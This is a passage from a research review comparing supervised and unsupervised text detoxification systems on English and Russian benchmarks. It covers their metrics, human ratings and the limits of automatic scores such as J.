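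CondBERT's high score should be read with some caution. Dale and colleagues attribute it to heuristics that each target one part of the metric: CondBERT penalizes toxic words to reduce toxicity, favors replacements similar to the original words to raise SIM, and uses a model trained to find plausible words to improve fluency. The test set probably also raised the score, since the most toxic sentences tend to contain words that a word-level classifier can find.

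A human evaluation, however, gave the same ranking. Five annotators with a background in language processing rated rewrites of 200 sentences as bad, partly acceptable or fully acceptable on each property, and each rewrite received three ratings. The joint scores were 0.55 for ParaGeDi, 0.50 for CondBERT and 0.27 for Mask&Infill. ParaGeDi's lead over CondBERT was statistically significant only for fluency.

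The systems were less reliable than these averages suggest. Only 20% of ParaGeDi's rewrites got full marks from all three annotators on all three properties, compared with 14% for CondBERT and about 1.5% for Mask&Infill. For all three systems, rewrites missed full marks mainly because they lost the original meaning.

### A gap to fill or a sentence to rewrite

CondBERT has to fill every gap, even when deleting the word would be enough. It turned "Cut the damn funding" into "cut the amount of the funding." Other sentences need a different structure. Replacing "fool" alone would not help much in "do some research before you make a fool of yourself," and CondBERT produced "before you make a bigger picture out of my life."

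Even when replacing a single word would be enough, BERT may predict the wrong one. CondBERT replaced "racists" with "politicians" and "selfish" with "misunderstood," and it turned a "lightweight fool" into a "lightweight world title contender." BERT predicts words that fit the context, and words with opposite meanings often fit the same context. Dale and colleagues judged that CondBERT kept the meaning in fewer than 40% of sentences.

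Mask&Infill had a cruder version of this problem. It had apparently learned that "compelling" marks non-toxic text, and used the word nearly everywhere, even where it was ungrammatical, as in "can someone please fix that compelling?" In another output, which was grammatical, it described an article as "compelling" when the writer had called it worthless.

ParaGeDi can delete a word or reorganise a sentence. It rewrote the funding example as "Cut the funding and move on to the next program," which is about as good as a human rewrite. But it can change any word, including inoffensive ones. It changed "im a rookie pilot" to say that the writer had "been a pilot for a while," and "the election was yours to lose" to "the election is to be won." Sometimes it replaced a swearword with a harmless word that looks similar, so a man who had called himself an "asshole" now said "I was an ad." About half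 of its rewrites conveyed the meaning more or less adequately.

*AMEND* prompts one small language model to write a minimal edit, a version in a civil tone and a broader paraphrase of each sentence, then selects among them. In 276 selections, it chose the minimal edit 56.9% of the time and the paraphrase 7.2%. But using the paraphrase for every sentence gave a higher J score than always using the minimal edit, about 0.51 against 0.46. Minimal edits may often be the best choice but fail badly when they aren't. The test was small, and the selection rule probably favoured rewrites close to the original, because it rejected those rated low for preserving meaning.

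### Masker and its silver data

CondBERT's word scores ignore context, so a word counts as equally toxic wherever it occurs. Malmi, Severyn and Rothe (2020), in *Unsupervised Text Style Transfer with Padded Masked Language Models*, had already found another way to choose what to edit. Their system, Masker, uses a masked model of the source style and another of the target style, and looks for the place where the two disagree most. (In practice, one model with two labels does both jobs.)

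For a span of words W, let Ŵ be the replacement that the target model prefers, and let L_T and L_S be the likelihoods that the target and source models assign, given the rest of the sentence. Masker edits the span with the highest score:

Score = [L_T(Ŵ) − L_T(W)] − max(0, L_S(Ŵ) − L_S(W))

The first bracket is large when the target model assigns a low probability to the original words and a much higher one to the replacement. This would also happen with a rare name or a spelling mistake, but then the source model would also assign the replacement a higher probability, and the second term would lower the score. The edits that still score high are those that make the sentence more typical of the target style in particular.

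Masker also lets the model remove words without replacing them. It gives the model four empty positions, and the model can fill any of them with a padding symbol that stands for no word. If the model pads all four, the masked text is deleted.

Malmi and colleagues tested Masker on review sentiment and sentence fusion (joining two sentences into one coherent text), but not on toxic text. In fusion, Masker's output matched the reference exactly in 12.65% of cases without training on any pairs, compared with 12.32% for a supervised editing model trained on 450 pairs. When they removed the second term of the score, Masker's accuracy dropped to 2.14%.

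Their most useful result about parallel data came from using Masker to make training data. They ran it in reverse on about 46,000 fused texts to produce rough unfused versions, which gave them "silver" pairs with machine-written inputs and human-written targets. They pre-trained three supervised models on these pairs and then trained them on real ones. Pre-training raised average accuracy by 13.37 percentage points with 450 real pairs and by 13.19 with 4,500, but by only 2.01 with 45,000.

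This may not work as well for detoxification. Masker split sentences with 23.18% accuracy, an easier task for it than fusing them, so the reverse direction gave fairly good data. The reverse of detoxification is making neutral text toxic, and Dale and colleagues argue that word replacement is bad at this. Rude words stand out and usually have neutral synonyms, but it is hard to tell which word in a neutral sentence could be replaced with a rude one. Running the system forwards, from toxic to neutral, avoids this problem, but the model then learns from machine-written targets. When Malmi and colleagues tried the forward approach on Yelp reviews, a supervised editor trained on Masker's output produced the right sentiment 49.6% of the time, against 40.9% for Masker itself. They think the editor's small vocabulary kept it from copying Masker's odder replacements.

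### MaRCo

*Detoxifying Text with MaRCo* (Hallinan, Liu and colleagues, 2022) combines masking and steering. The method uses three copies of BART: an unchanged base model, an "expert" given further denoising training on a million non-toxic comments, and an "anti-expert" given the same training on 100,000 toxic ones.

To find suspicious words, MaRCo hides each token in turn and obtains a probability distribution over possible fillers from the expert (P⁺) and the anti-expert (P⁻). The distance between them is

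dᵢ = ½ KL(P⁺ ‖ P⁻) + ½ KL(P⁻ ‖ P⁺)

where KL is the same measure of difference as in DLSM's training. MaRCo divides each distance by the sentence's average and masks the tokens that come out above 1.2. Because the cut-off is relative, it will mask something in almost any sentence, however polite.

Most of these false alarms do no harm, because masking a word doesn't oblige MaRCo to replace it. The base model reads the original sentence and tends to copy it, while the expert and anti-expert read the masked version. MaRCo then combines their scores for the next token:

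P = softmax(z + α₁z⁺ − α₂z⁻)

Here z, z⁺ and z⁻ are the logits (scores before conversion into probabilities) of the base model, the expert and the anti-expert, and α₁ and α₂ are weights. Adding logits amounts to multiplying probabilities, so the formula raises a token's probability if the expert gives it a high probability and lowers it if the anti-expert does. When the expert and anti-expert roughly agree, the base model puts the original word back. Since BART can fill a mask with several tokens or none, MaRCo can also delete words.

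Hallinan and colleagues wanted to handle offensive text without swearwords, so they tested MaRCo on quotations from a blog about microaggressions, posts from a similar Reddit forum, and hate speech that people had written to fool a classifier. On all three test sets, MaRCo's outputs had the lowest perplexity and the lowest average toxicity according to Perspective, a public toxicity classifier. Their toxicity scores were only slightly lower than CondBERT's: 0.141 against 0.148 on the blog, 0.186 against 0.190 on Reddit, and 0.277 against 0.293 on the hate speech. CondBERT's outputs stayed slightly closer to the input.

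People saw a larger difference. Crowd workers compared pairs of rewrites and judged MaRCo's less toxic 2.2 times as often as CondBERT's, and 1.9 times as often as ParaGeDi's. They could also flag bad grammar, but nobody asked them whether the rewrites kept the original meaning, so a rewrite could win by dropping the point of the sentence. In one of the paper's examples, the advice to "talk like a white person" becomes "talk like a good person," which removes the racial remark but also loses what the speaker was saying.

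The comparison was also a little unfair to the older systems. Hallinan and colleagues tried up to 648 combinations of settings for MaRCo but only two settings for CondBERT. They ran ParaGeDi without beam search or its final step of choosing among candidates, so that all systems would generate text in the same way. In Dale and colleagues' tests, removing beam search alone had cut ParaGeDi's J from 0.50 to 0.41.

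Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2024) later found the reverse ranking in *Mitigating Text Toxicity with Counterfactual Generation*, where they ran all three systems on texts from the same sources and scored the outputs with a different toxicity classifier. Depending on the source, the classifier rated 92–98% of CondBERT's outputs as non-toxic, compared with 90–92% of ParaGeDi's and 70–82% of MaRCo's. Five annotators who ranked rewrites of 20 texts per source also found CondBERT's the least toxic for two of the three sources. Because the ranking depends so much on the classifier and the raters, there is no good reason to call any of the three systems the best at removing subtle toxicity.

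In the same test, ParaGeDi's outputs kept only 31–37% of the original wording, by a measure based on edit distance, against 47–68% for CondBERT. But their embedding similarity to the input was as high as CondBERT's or higher, so by that measure ParaGeDi changed more words without losing more of the content.

Hate speech was much harder on CondBERT in an experiment by Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *LLM in the Loop*. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite hateful posts, trained BART on the resulting synthetic pairs, and ran the older systems on the same test posts without retraining them:

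| System | STA | SIM | FL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged input | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| Mask&Infill | 0.43 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| CondBERT | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| ParaGeDi | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| BART trained on synthetic pairs | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.71 |

CondBERT's fluency was 0.05 on these posts, down from 0.77 in the 2021 comparison, which used a similar classifier. The posts were already rough, but that can't explain so large a drop. The number of slurs to replace or a problem in the set-up may be responsible. Mask&Infill left most of the hate in place. ParaGeDi performed best and came fairly close to BART, even though BART had trained on posts and rewrites of the same kind as those in the test.

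## English: the direct comparison on ParaDetox

In the hate speech experiment, BART was trained on rewrites by GPT-4o-mini and scored only slightly higher than ParaGeDi. Logacheva and colleagues had earlier trained BART on rewrites by people and compared it with ten systems that used no parallel data, including ParaGeDi and CondBERT. BART's lead over those two was small on the automatic joint score but very large in human ratings. People judged 76% of BART's rewrites good in every respect, compared with 37% of ParaGeDi's and 15% of CondBERT's.

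### Three crowd tasks

Logacheva and colleagues took 7,000 toxic sentences each from Jigsaw's comments, Reddit and Twitter. They chose sentences of 5 to 20 tokens that a classifier called toxic with a confidence above 0.8, then ran three tasks on the crowdsourcing platform Yandex.Toloka:

1. A worker rewrites the sentence so that it no longer sounds offensive and still means the same, or presses "I can't rewrite the text" and picks a reason.
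2. Other workers see the original next to the rewrite and say whether the two mean the same.
3. Workers see the rewrite alone and say whether it contains insults or swearwords.

Three to five workers answered each question in the second and third tasks. Logacheva and colleagues combined the answers with a statistical method that gave more weight to workers who usually agreed with the rest, and discarded any result with a confidence of 90% or less.

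Writers were paid for a rewrite only if it passed both checks, and for pressing the button only if at least one other worker had pressed it for the same sentence. Nobody managed to rewrite some sentences, such as "they simply are too stupid to do otherwise" and "xman is either an idiot or a psychopath or maybe both," which contain little besides the insult.

60% of the sentences got at least one acceptable rewrite, at a cost of about $0.07 each. The Jigsaw comments were the hardest to rewrite, with 3,054 successes out of 7,000, compared with 4,947 for Reddit and 4,609 for Twitter. Removing or replacing one of the most common swearwords made up 28% of the changes for Reddit and 22% for Twitter, but only 3% for Jigsaw.

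Without being asked, the workers corrected typos and punctuation and swapped slang for standard English, and some replaced neutral words such as "dead" and "murder" with euphemisms. A model trained on their rewrites can learn to make the same changes.

Logacheva and colleagues took the second set of pairs from ParaNMT, selecting paraphrases with one toxic and one neutral side and a cosine similarity between 0.65 and 0.8. Below that range the two sentences often weren't paraphrases, and above it they were usually both toxic or both neutral. This left 500,000 pairs, 1% of the corpus. Workers approved only 23% of the sample they checked, so an approved pair cost $0.08, slightly more than a newly written one. The two sides of an approved pair also differ more, with 2.54 changes per sentence against 1.36 in ParaDetox, because the pairs came from translation software that wasn't designed to preserve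 the wording.

### BART against ten other systems

Logacheva and colleagues set aside 671 sentences for testing and checked by hand that each could be detoxified and that its rewrite was clean. They trained BART-base, the smaller version of BART, on the other 11,939 sentences and their rewrites. For the human ratings, six researchers in language processing marked outputs for 200 of the test sentences as good or bad on each property, with three raters per output. The last column gives the share of outputs rated good on all three properties.

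| System | STA | SIM | FL | J | Human joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART trained on ParaDetox | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.89 | **0.68** | **0.76** |
| CondBERT | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| ParaGeDi | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| DRG-Template | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.51 | – |
| Mask&Infill | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.48 | – |
| Delete | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| DRG-Retrieve | 0.97 | 0.36 | 0.86 | 0.31 | – |
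| DLSM | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.25 | – |
| SST | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.19 | 0.10 | – |
| Duplicate | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.02 | – |
| BART without further training | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.01 | – |
| Human rewrites | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.66 | – |

The gap between BART and the best unsupervised systems is 0.06 on J and 0.39 in the human ratings. The human figure is more trustworthy because J ranks BART above the human rewrites and CondBERT well above Delete, while the raters ranked both pairs the other way round.

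Over DLSM and SST, BART's lead on J was much larger, at 0.43 and 0.58.

Most of the unsupervised systems scored lower than an unchanged copy of the input on BLEU, which measures word overlap with the human rewrite. The copy scored 53.86, CondBERT 42.45 and ParaGeDi 25.39. The copy scored so high because the workers had changed so little when rewriting. On J, all of the unsupervised systems beat copying, so Logacheva and colleagues' remark that most of them did worse than changing nothing is true only of BLEU.

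There is at least no reason to suspect that the researchers ran the older systems carelessly, since several of them, including David Dale, had built CondBERT and ParaGeDi the year before.

### Where the human gap comes from

The raters' separate marks point to a single weakness:

| System | Non-toxic | Same meaning | Fluent | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART trained on ParaDetox | 0.83 | 0.925 | 0.96 | 0.76 |
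| ParaGeDi | 0.93 | 0.415 | 0.87 | 0.37 |
| Delete | 0.785 | 0.445 | 0.365 | 0.21 |
| CondBERT | 0.935 | 0.25 | 0.615 | 0.15 |

CondBERT and ParaGeDi removed toxicity more reliably than BART. They did worse overall because ParaGeDi changed the sentence's meaning in more than half of cases and CondBERT in three quarters.

By a rough calculation, loss of meaning accounts for the entire gap between BART and ParaGeDi. If the three properties were independent, the joint score would be their product, which is 0.83 × 0.925 × 0.96 = 0.74 for BART and 0.93 × 0.415 × 0.87 = 0.34 for ParaGeDi. Both are close to the real joint scores. Replacing ParaGeDi's meaning score with BART's raises its product to 0.75. The same change raises CondBERT's product only from 0.14 to 0.53, because CondBERT also has a problem with fluency.

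The automatic SIM scores barely reflect how much better BART preserved meaning than CondBERT. BART scored 0.86 and CondBERT 0.77, but BART kept the meaning in 92.5% of sentences and CondBERT in 25%.

One of the published examples is the complaint "economies of venezuela, iraq, etc still shit." The systems ended the sentence as follows:

| System | End of the rewrite |
|---|---|
| Delete | "etc still." |
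| CondBERT | "etc still exist today." |
| ParaGeDi | "etc still intact." |
| BART trained on ParaDetox | "etc are still bad." |

CondBERT and ParaGeDi both produced clean English that a toxicity classifier would rate as non-toxic, but their rewrites lost the writer's criticism of these economies. BART, by contrast, was trained on thousands of examples in which a person had turned a crude criticism into a mild one.

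Other examples go wrong in the same way. ParaGeDi turned a writer's profane refusal to do as he was told into "I'll do what you say." Another writer said, in cruder words, that at least one party cared about humans after birth. ParaGeDi wrote that the party "doesn't believe in human life after birth," and CondBERT that it "gives a whole story about humans after birth." BART kept the meaning with "cares about humans after birth." BART also made mistakes, such as "Because it reposted so much," but these were mostly grammatical slips or lost detail. Logacheva and colleagues picked the examples, but the ratings show the same pattern.

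### "All models" and "a large margin"

In their abstract, Logacheva and colleagues write that all their models trained on pairs beat the best unsupervised models "by a large margin." They trained five versions of BART:

| Training pairs | STA | SIM | FL | J | Human joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaDetox, all rewrites | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| ParaDetox, one rewrite per sentence | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.65 | – |
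| ParaDetox, 1,000 samples | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.62 | – |
| ParaNMT, 1,393 approved pairs | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| ParaNMT, 500,000 unchecked pairs | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.48 | – |

The claim is wrong on J. CondBERT and ParaGeDi scored 0.62, and only two of the five BART versions beat them. The version trained on 1,000 ParaDetox samples tied with them, and both ParaNMT versions scored lower. BART trained on half a million unchecked pairs did no better than Mask&Infill and slightly worse than DRG-Template.

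Differences in training could partly explain even the leads of 0.03 and 0.06. In *COUNT*, Abdollah Pour, Farinneya and colleagues (2023) trained BART on the same ParaDetox pairs with the same kind of loss and got a J of 0.71. Yu and colleagues (2025) repeated the training and got 0.66, while the model released by Logacheva and colleagues still scored 0.68 in their evaluation. The three teams may have used different settings or sizes of BART. Either way, J varied by 0.05 with the same training pairs, which is nearly as much as the larger lead.

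The claim of "a large margin" holds for both versions that people rated. The weaker one beat ParaGeDi by 0.13, or about 26 of the 200 sentences. Nobody rated the other three versions, so the claim is a guess for them.

### How many pairs it takes

Logacheva and colleagues also trained BART on ParaDetox subsets of increasing size. Similarity and fluency hardly depend on the amount of data, because BART starts out copying its input and a copy scores well on both. It has to learn to remove the toxicity. STA rose from 0.01 before training to 0.83 after 1,000 samples and 0.89 after the full set, so the first thousand samples produced nearly all of the gain. At $0.07 per sentence, they cost around $70.

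The ParaDetox paper concludes that 1,000 pairs are enough for good detoxification, but adds that this needs more investigation because the models trained on different amounts of data were scored only automatically. That caution is justified, because ParaGeDi and CondBERT both had a J of 0.62 but human scores of 0.37 and 0.15, so J can't show how people would have rated the model trained on 1,000 pairs. They would probably have rated it much higher than those two, since the model trained on the approved ParaNMT pairs had a lower J and still got a human score of 0.50.

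In ParaNMT, the 1,393 pairs that workers had approved were clearly more useful than the 500,000 unchecked ones. Most of the unchecked pairs were presumably bad, since workers rejected 77% of the sample.

Extra rewrites of the same sentence added little. Logacheva and colleagues treat the results with one rewrite per sentence and with several as equal, although J was 0.65 in one case and 0.68 in the other.

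### The same sources and the same workers

Apart from having pairs, BART had the advantage that its training sentences came from the same three sources as the test sentences, and the same crowd had rewritten both under the same rules. Dale and colleagues had trained CondBERT and ParaGeDi on Jigsaw comments, which make up only about a quarter of ParaDetox. The test set also excludes sentences that workers couldn't repair, which probably favours a model that has learned to make small repairs.

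The best answer to this objection comes from the version of BART trained on the approved ParaNMT pairs. Those pairs don't come from online comments, and crowd workers wrote neither side of them, yet BART still got a human score of 0.50. It kept the meaning in 70.5% of sentences, compared with 41.5% for ParaGeDi, but removed toxicity less often (75% against 93%). The comparison is fairly well matched because ParaGeDi's paraphraser also learned from part of ParaNMT.

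Training pairs from another source also helped, but pairs from ParaDetox, the source of the test set, helped more. The drop from 0.76 to 0.50 reflects both the change of source and the size of the ParaNMT set, which was about a ninth as large. With similar amounts of data, ParaDetox gave a J of 0.62 and ParaNMT 0.55. The ParaNMT pairs aren't fully independent of the test set, because workers approved them by answering the same questions about meaning and toxicity that were used for the test set.

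Yu and colleagues tested the released ParaDetox model, a BART trained on the ParaDetox data, on unfamiliar text. On its own test set, 90% of its outputs passed as non-toxic. This fell to 78% on a general detoxification dataset from Hugging Face and to 59% on data made for an earlier system called DetoxLLM. Similarity stayed high on both, at 0.92 and 0.84, which suggests that the model mostly preserved meaning and failed by leaving the toxic wording in place. The DetoxLLM texts are full of web addresses, usernames and emojis, which may have made them especially difficult. Yu and colleagues ran no unsupervised system on either dataset, so the test doesn't show whether the gap between supervised and unsupervised systems narrows on unfamiliar text.

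### What BART brings with it

The systems in the 2022 comparison also start from different pre-trained models, or in the case of DLSM and SST from none. BART without further training scored a J of 0.01, so it can't detoxify, but it had already learned in pre-training to reproduce a sentence, which is a very good start for keeping the meaning. Logacheva and colleagues are therefore only partly right to take the score as proof that the success is due to training on pairs and not to BART's own ability.

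The choice of base model seems to matter a great deal. When Yu and colleagues trained T5 on the full set of ParaDetox pairs, it reached a J of 0.47, against 0.66 for BART in the same experiment. That is lower than the published scores of CondBERT and ParaGeDi, which used no such pairs. T5's refusals on 41 of the 671 test sentences account for some of the shortfall, but 6% of the test set is too little to explain most of it.

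Another group's data shows the same dependence. For *APPDIA*, Atwell, Hassan and Alikhani (2022) collected offensive comments that moderators had removed from 14 Reddit forums. Three expert sociolinguists, paid $30 an hour, rewrote about 2,000 of them. They changed single words where that was enough, rephrased the whole comment where it wasn't, and discarded comments they couldn't clean up without changing the intent. Atwell and colleagues then used the pairs of original and rewritten comments to train BART, T5 and DialoGPT, a model already trained on Reddit conversations to write replies.

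| Output | Rated inoffensive | BLEU with the original | BLEU with the expert rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 44.7% | 76.2 | 65.1 |
| T5 | 51.3% | 74.8 | 65.3 |
| DialoGPT | 66.3% | 45.3 | 42.5 |
| Expert rewrites | 68% | 60.1 | – |

BART and T5 stayed close to the original and left in much of the offence. DialoGPT cleaned up almost as many comments as the experts did, but rewrote so freely that it lost the content. In one example it turned a remark about Republicans into one about Democrats, and in another it rewrote a comment calling someone soft as "Youre being so rude." All three models were trained on the same human pairs, so pairs alone don't guarantee that a model keeps the meaning, and some of BART's 0.925 in the ParaDetox ratings must be due to the model itself rather than the training pairs.

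In *APPDIA*, Atwell and colleagues improved DialoGPT by marking how the parts of a comment relate to each other and to the post it answers. One expert compared 100 outputs and found that the new version kept the content better in 48 cases and the old version in 36. The paper did not test an unsupervised system, so it is only indirect evidence that training on parallel pairs helps.

The habit of copying also explains why BART trailed CondBERT and ParaGeDi on toxicity. Abdollah Pour and colleagues tried to break it with an additional loss:

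L = −log [ P(y | x) / (P(y | x) + P(x | x)) ]

Here P(y | x) is the probability the model gives to the human rewrite, and P(x | x) is the probability it gives to an exact copy of the toxic input. Most words are the same in both, so their probabilities roughly cancel in the fraction. Suppose the shared words together have a probability of 0.5, the neutral replacement 0.2 and the insult 0.6. The fraction is then 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.30) = 0.25. If the shared words had a probability of only 0.01, the fraction would still be 0.002 / (0.002 + 0.006) = 0.25. The loss therefore acts on the words that differ. An older penalty, −log(1 − P(x | x)), discourages all copying, including of harmless words that the model should copy.

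On ParaDetox, the new loss raised STA from 0.89 to 0.91 and J from 0.71 to 0.74. The gains were larger on the *APPDIA* pairs, where STA rose from 0.69 to 0.85 and J from 0.60 to 0.68. Abdollah Pour and colleagues noticed a side effect. In one case, the model replaced a vulgar description of some people with "they," which removed the vulgarity but left it unclear who was meant. A model trained without pairs couldn't use this loss, because computing it requires y.

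It would have been fairer to compare BART with an unsupervised system also built on BART. MaRCo is one and uses the same BART-base model, but Hallinan and colleagues tested it on microaggressions and hate speech instead of ParaDetox.

### Later systems trained without pairs

Later papers on English mostly reuse the unsupervised scores from 2022. *DiffuDetox* and *COUNT* both reprint them, but give CondBERT's fluency as 0.88 instead of the original 0.82. *DiffuDetox* also cites Logacheva and colleagues for the claim that J is "highly correlated" with human ratings, but they found almost no correlation.

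*Learning from Response not Preference* adds a new unsupervised system, SRO, with a J of 0.66. SRO starts from a T5 paraphraser and trains on toxic Jigsaw sentences without any rewrites. The model paraphrases a sentence, and a separate classifier checks the result. If the paraphrase passes, training makes it more probable and the toxic original less probable. If it fails, training only makes the paraphrase less probable, because there is no good version to make more probable.

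The comparison table repeats the 2022 scores, apparently for the same test set, but leaves out every BART model trained on parallel data. If the best of them were included, SRO would rank second on J, 0.02 behind it. A system trained without parallel data therefore nearly matches the original BART on this metric.

Nobody rated its outputs, so it is unclear whether it has caught up in quality. Its SIM of 0.84 and STA of 0.86 look promising, and are much closer to BART's scores than to CondBERT's. Some of the published rewrites are good, such as "This whole article is not that good" for a cruder verdict, but "No room for those bad exploits" is an odd rewrite of a complaint about stupid antics. The method depends heavily on its classifier. When the researchers made the classifier pass 10% of paraphrases regardless of their toxicity, J fell from 0.66 to 0.38.

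*AMEND* also reports a joint score of 0.66, for a small prompted model with no training on pairs, but calculates it differently. It uses word overlap with the human rewrite instead of SIM, and counts a text as non-toxic if it contains no word from a list. The 100 test sentences come from the ParaDetox training set and all contain a listed word. Simply masking the listed words scored 0.28 on this measure. *AMEND* does not compare its model with a BART trained on pairs, so its results do not show how large the gap is.

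Yu and colleagues ran the cleanest test of what pairs add, keeping the base model fixed. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a general instruction-following language model, by rewarding better rewrites. The model wrote four rewrites of each toxic sentence, a program scored them for non-toxicity and similarity to the input, and training favoured those that scored above the average of the four. In some runs, they first trained the model on a fifth of the ParaDetox pairs.

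| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | STA | J | Refusals out of 671 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, instruction only | 0.58 | 0.30 | 278 |
| Reward only | 0.78 | 0.53 | 99 |
| Pairs, then reward | 0.95 | 0.68 | – |
| Pairs filtered for similarity, then reward | 0.96 | 0.70 | – |

Pairs raised J by 0.15, from 0.53 to 0.68, but much of this difference came from refusals, which have little to do with rewriting. Without pairs, the model refused to rewrite 99 of the sentences, presumably because its developers had trained it to avoid toxic material, and each refusal counted as a J of 0. Its average over the 572 sentences it answered was 0.62, which leaves a gap of about 0.06, or somewhat more if the refused sentences were the hardest ones.

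The run without pairs may still have benefited slightly from the paired data. Yu and colleagues trained the toxicity classifier used for the reward on the ParaDetox training set, so the classifier's training data probably included the human rewrites as examples of neutral text, though not matched to their originals.

More pairs brought no further benefit. With filtering and the reward, J was 0.69 when the model started from a tenth of the pairs, 0.70 with a fifth and 0.67 with two fifths. Yu and colleagues suggest that a model trained too much on pairs produces four rewrites of nearly equal quality, so their rewards barely differ.

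## Russian: masked replacement against generators trained on pairs

The English results come mostly from one test set and one research group. Russian was the second language to get thousands of human-written pairs, so it offers a first check on those results. The check isn't fully independent, because much the same group collected the Russian pairs. In the main Russian comparison, people accepted 61% of the rewrites from a standard model trained on pairs, compared with 17% for masked replacement and 16% for deleting rude words. An earlier experiment with only 200 pairs gave a different result.

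### Two hundred pairs

Dementieva, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2021), in *Methods for Detoxification of Texts for the Russian Language*, compared a Russian CondBERT with detoxGPT, their name for a rewriter built on ruGPT3, the Russian counterpart of GPT-2. They had 163,187 labelled comments from the social networks Odnoklassniki and Pikabu, about a fifth of them toxic. CondBERT got its word scores from this collection. For detoxGPT, the researchers picked 200 toxic sentences at random and rewrote them by hand. They tried three set-ups:

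- **Zero-shot:** the model sees the Russian word for "paraphrase", the toxic sentence and the marker ">>>", and continues from there.
- **Few-shot:** the prompt also contains example pairs, but the model gets no further training.
- **Fine-tuned:** the model trains on the 200 pairs.

Only fine-tuning gave usable results. In the zero-shot set-up, 93% of the smallest model's outputs passed as non-toxic, but only because they were unrelated to the input. With examples in the prompt, the outputs stayed closer to the input, and only 17% passed.

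The researchers scored the systems automatically on 10,000 toxic sentences. Four of the researchers also rated outputs for 200 sentences, which they had chosen because they were intelligible and could be detoxified. In the table, a "perfect" output is non-toxic, fluent and fully faithful to the input, while a "good" one may be only partly fluent.

| System | STA | SIM | Perplexity | Geometric mean | Good, of 200 | Perfect, of 200 |
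|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| detoxGPT-large, 200 pairs | 0.61 | 0.77 | 37 | **0.23** | **47** | 19 |
| Retrieve | 0.91 | 0.85 | 66 | 0.22 | 4 | 4 |
| CondBERT, Geotrend model | 0.66 | 0.86 | 210 | 0.14 | 36 | 23 |
| CondBERT, RuBERT model | 0.52 | 0.86 | 247 | 0.12 | 30 | 23 |
| Delete | 0.27 | 0.96 | 264 | 0.10 | 40 | **32** |

The model trained on pairs had the highest geometric mean, but that metric is a poor guide here. Retrieve, which only returns the most similar non-toxic comment in the collection, came within 0.01 of the top score. Its similarity score (SIM) was 0.85 because the researchers measured similarity by averaging word vectors. When they judged similarity of meaning themselves, Retrieve scored 0.08.

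DetoxGPT, the model trained on pairs, did not win overall. It led the human ratings on non-toxicity, at 0.85, and had the most good outputs, but Delete had the most perfect ones, and both versions of CondBERT also had more than detoxGPT. DetoxGPT tended to keep writing past the end of the sentence, adding repeated or irrelevant words. Delete also came first when raters judged whether each output would be appropriate in a civil conversation (0.14), with CondBERT (0.10) and detoxGPT (0.09) nearly tied.

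Two hundred pairs were evidently too few for this kind of model. The English GPT-2 trained on 200 pairs had done badly as well.

### RUSSE-2022

A year later, Russian researchers had thousands of pairs. *RUSSE-2022* (2022) describes the contest built around them as the first detoxification competition with parallel training data and manual evaluation. The organisers collected the pairs with the same three crowd tasks used for the English ParaDetox. *Methods for Fighting Harmful Multilingual Textual Content* (Dementieva, 2022) reports that about 8,500 of the 30,000 toxic sentences they started with got an acceptable rewrite. That is 28%, compared with 60% in English. Many of the Russian sentences contained little besides rude phrases.

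The competition version has 8,622 toxic sentences, with 6,947 for training, 800 for validation and 875 for testing. Some have several rewrites, so the training set has 11,090 pairs.

Logacheva and colleagues provided four baselines: Duplicate, Delete, a ruT5-base model (a Russian T5) fine-tuned on the pairs, and ruPrompts. ruPrompts leaves ruGPT3 unchanged and trains only a set of vectors fed in with the input. Dementieva lists it among the unsupervised systems, but its vectors were almost certainly trained on the competition's pairs.

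Ten teams took part, and nearly all of them trained on the pairs. RoBERTa-replace, a relative of CondBERT, came closest to being unsupervised. It used a classifier to find toxic words and a masked language model to suggest substitutes, and it deleted a word if no substitute was acceptable. The classifier was trained on the competition data, but apparently only to recognize which words were toxic, not to learn how people had rewritten them.

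Native speakers on a crowdsourcing platform rated the outputs, with 10 to 12 people answering each question. The table leaves out three of the entries.

| System | J | Non-toxic | Same meaning | Fluent | Human joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rewrites | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.89 | **0.65** |
| ruT5-clean | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| ruT5-base baseline | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.61 |
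| ruT5-large | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| Levenshtein editing | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| ruT5-finetune | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| ruPrompts | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.49 |
| ruGPT3-filter | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| RoBERTa-replace | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.17 |
| Delete | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| Duplicate | 0.24 | 0.11 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
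| Adversarial | **0.87** | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.02 |

The rankings by J and by human judges differ greatly at the top. The adversarial entry ranked first on J but last with human judges, below even the unchanged input. Its team had added machine-generated sentences to the training data, choosing those with the highest automatic scores. Human rewrites ranked eleventh on J but first with human judges. The organisers' ruT5 baseline ranked seventh on J, but the judges rated only one system higher, ruT5-clean, and that difference was not statistically significant.

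The high J of ruT5-large also calls for caution, because its team generated 20 candidates for each sentence and kept the one with the highest J. Dementieva's thesis reports the same scores and presents its score of 0.78 as a lead of 0.25 over the best baseline, but people rated ruT5-large about the same as the smaller ruT5-base.

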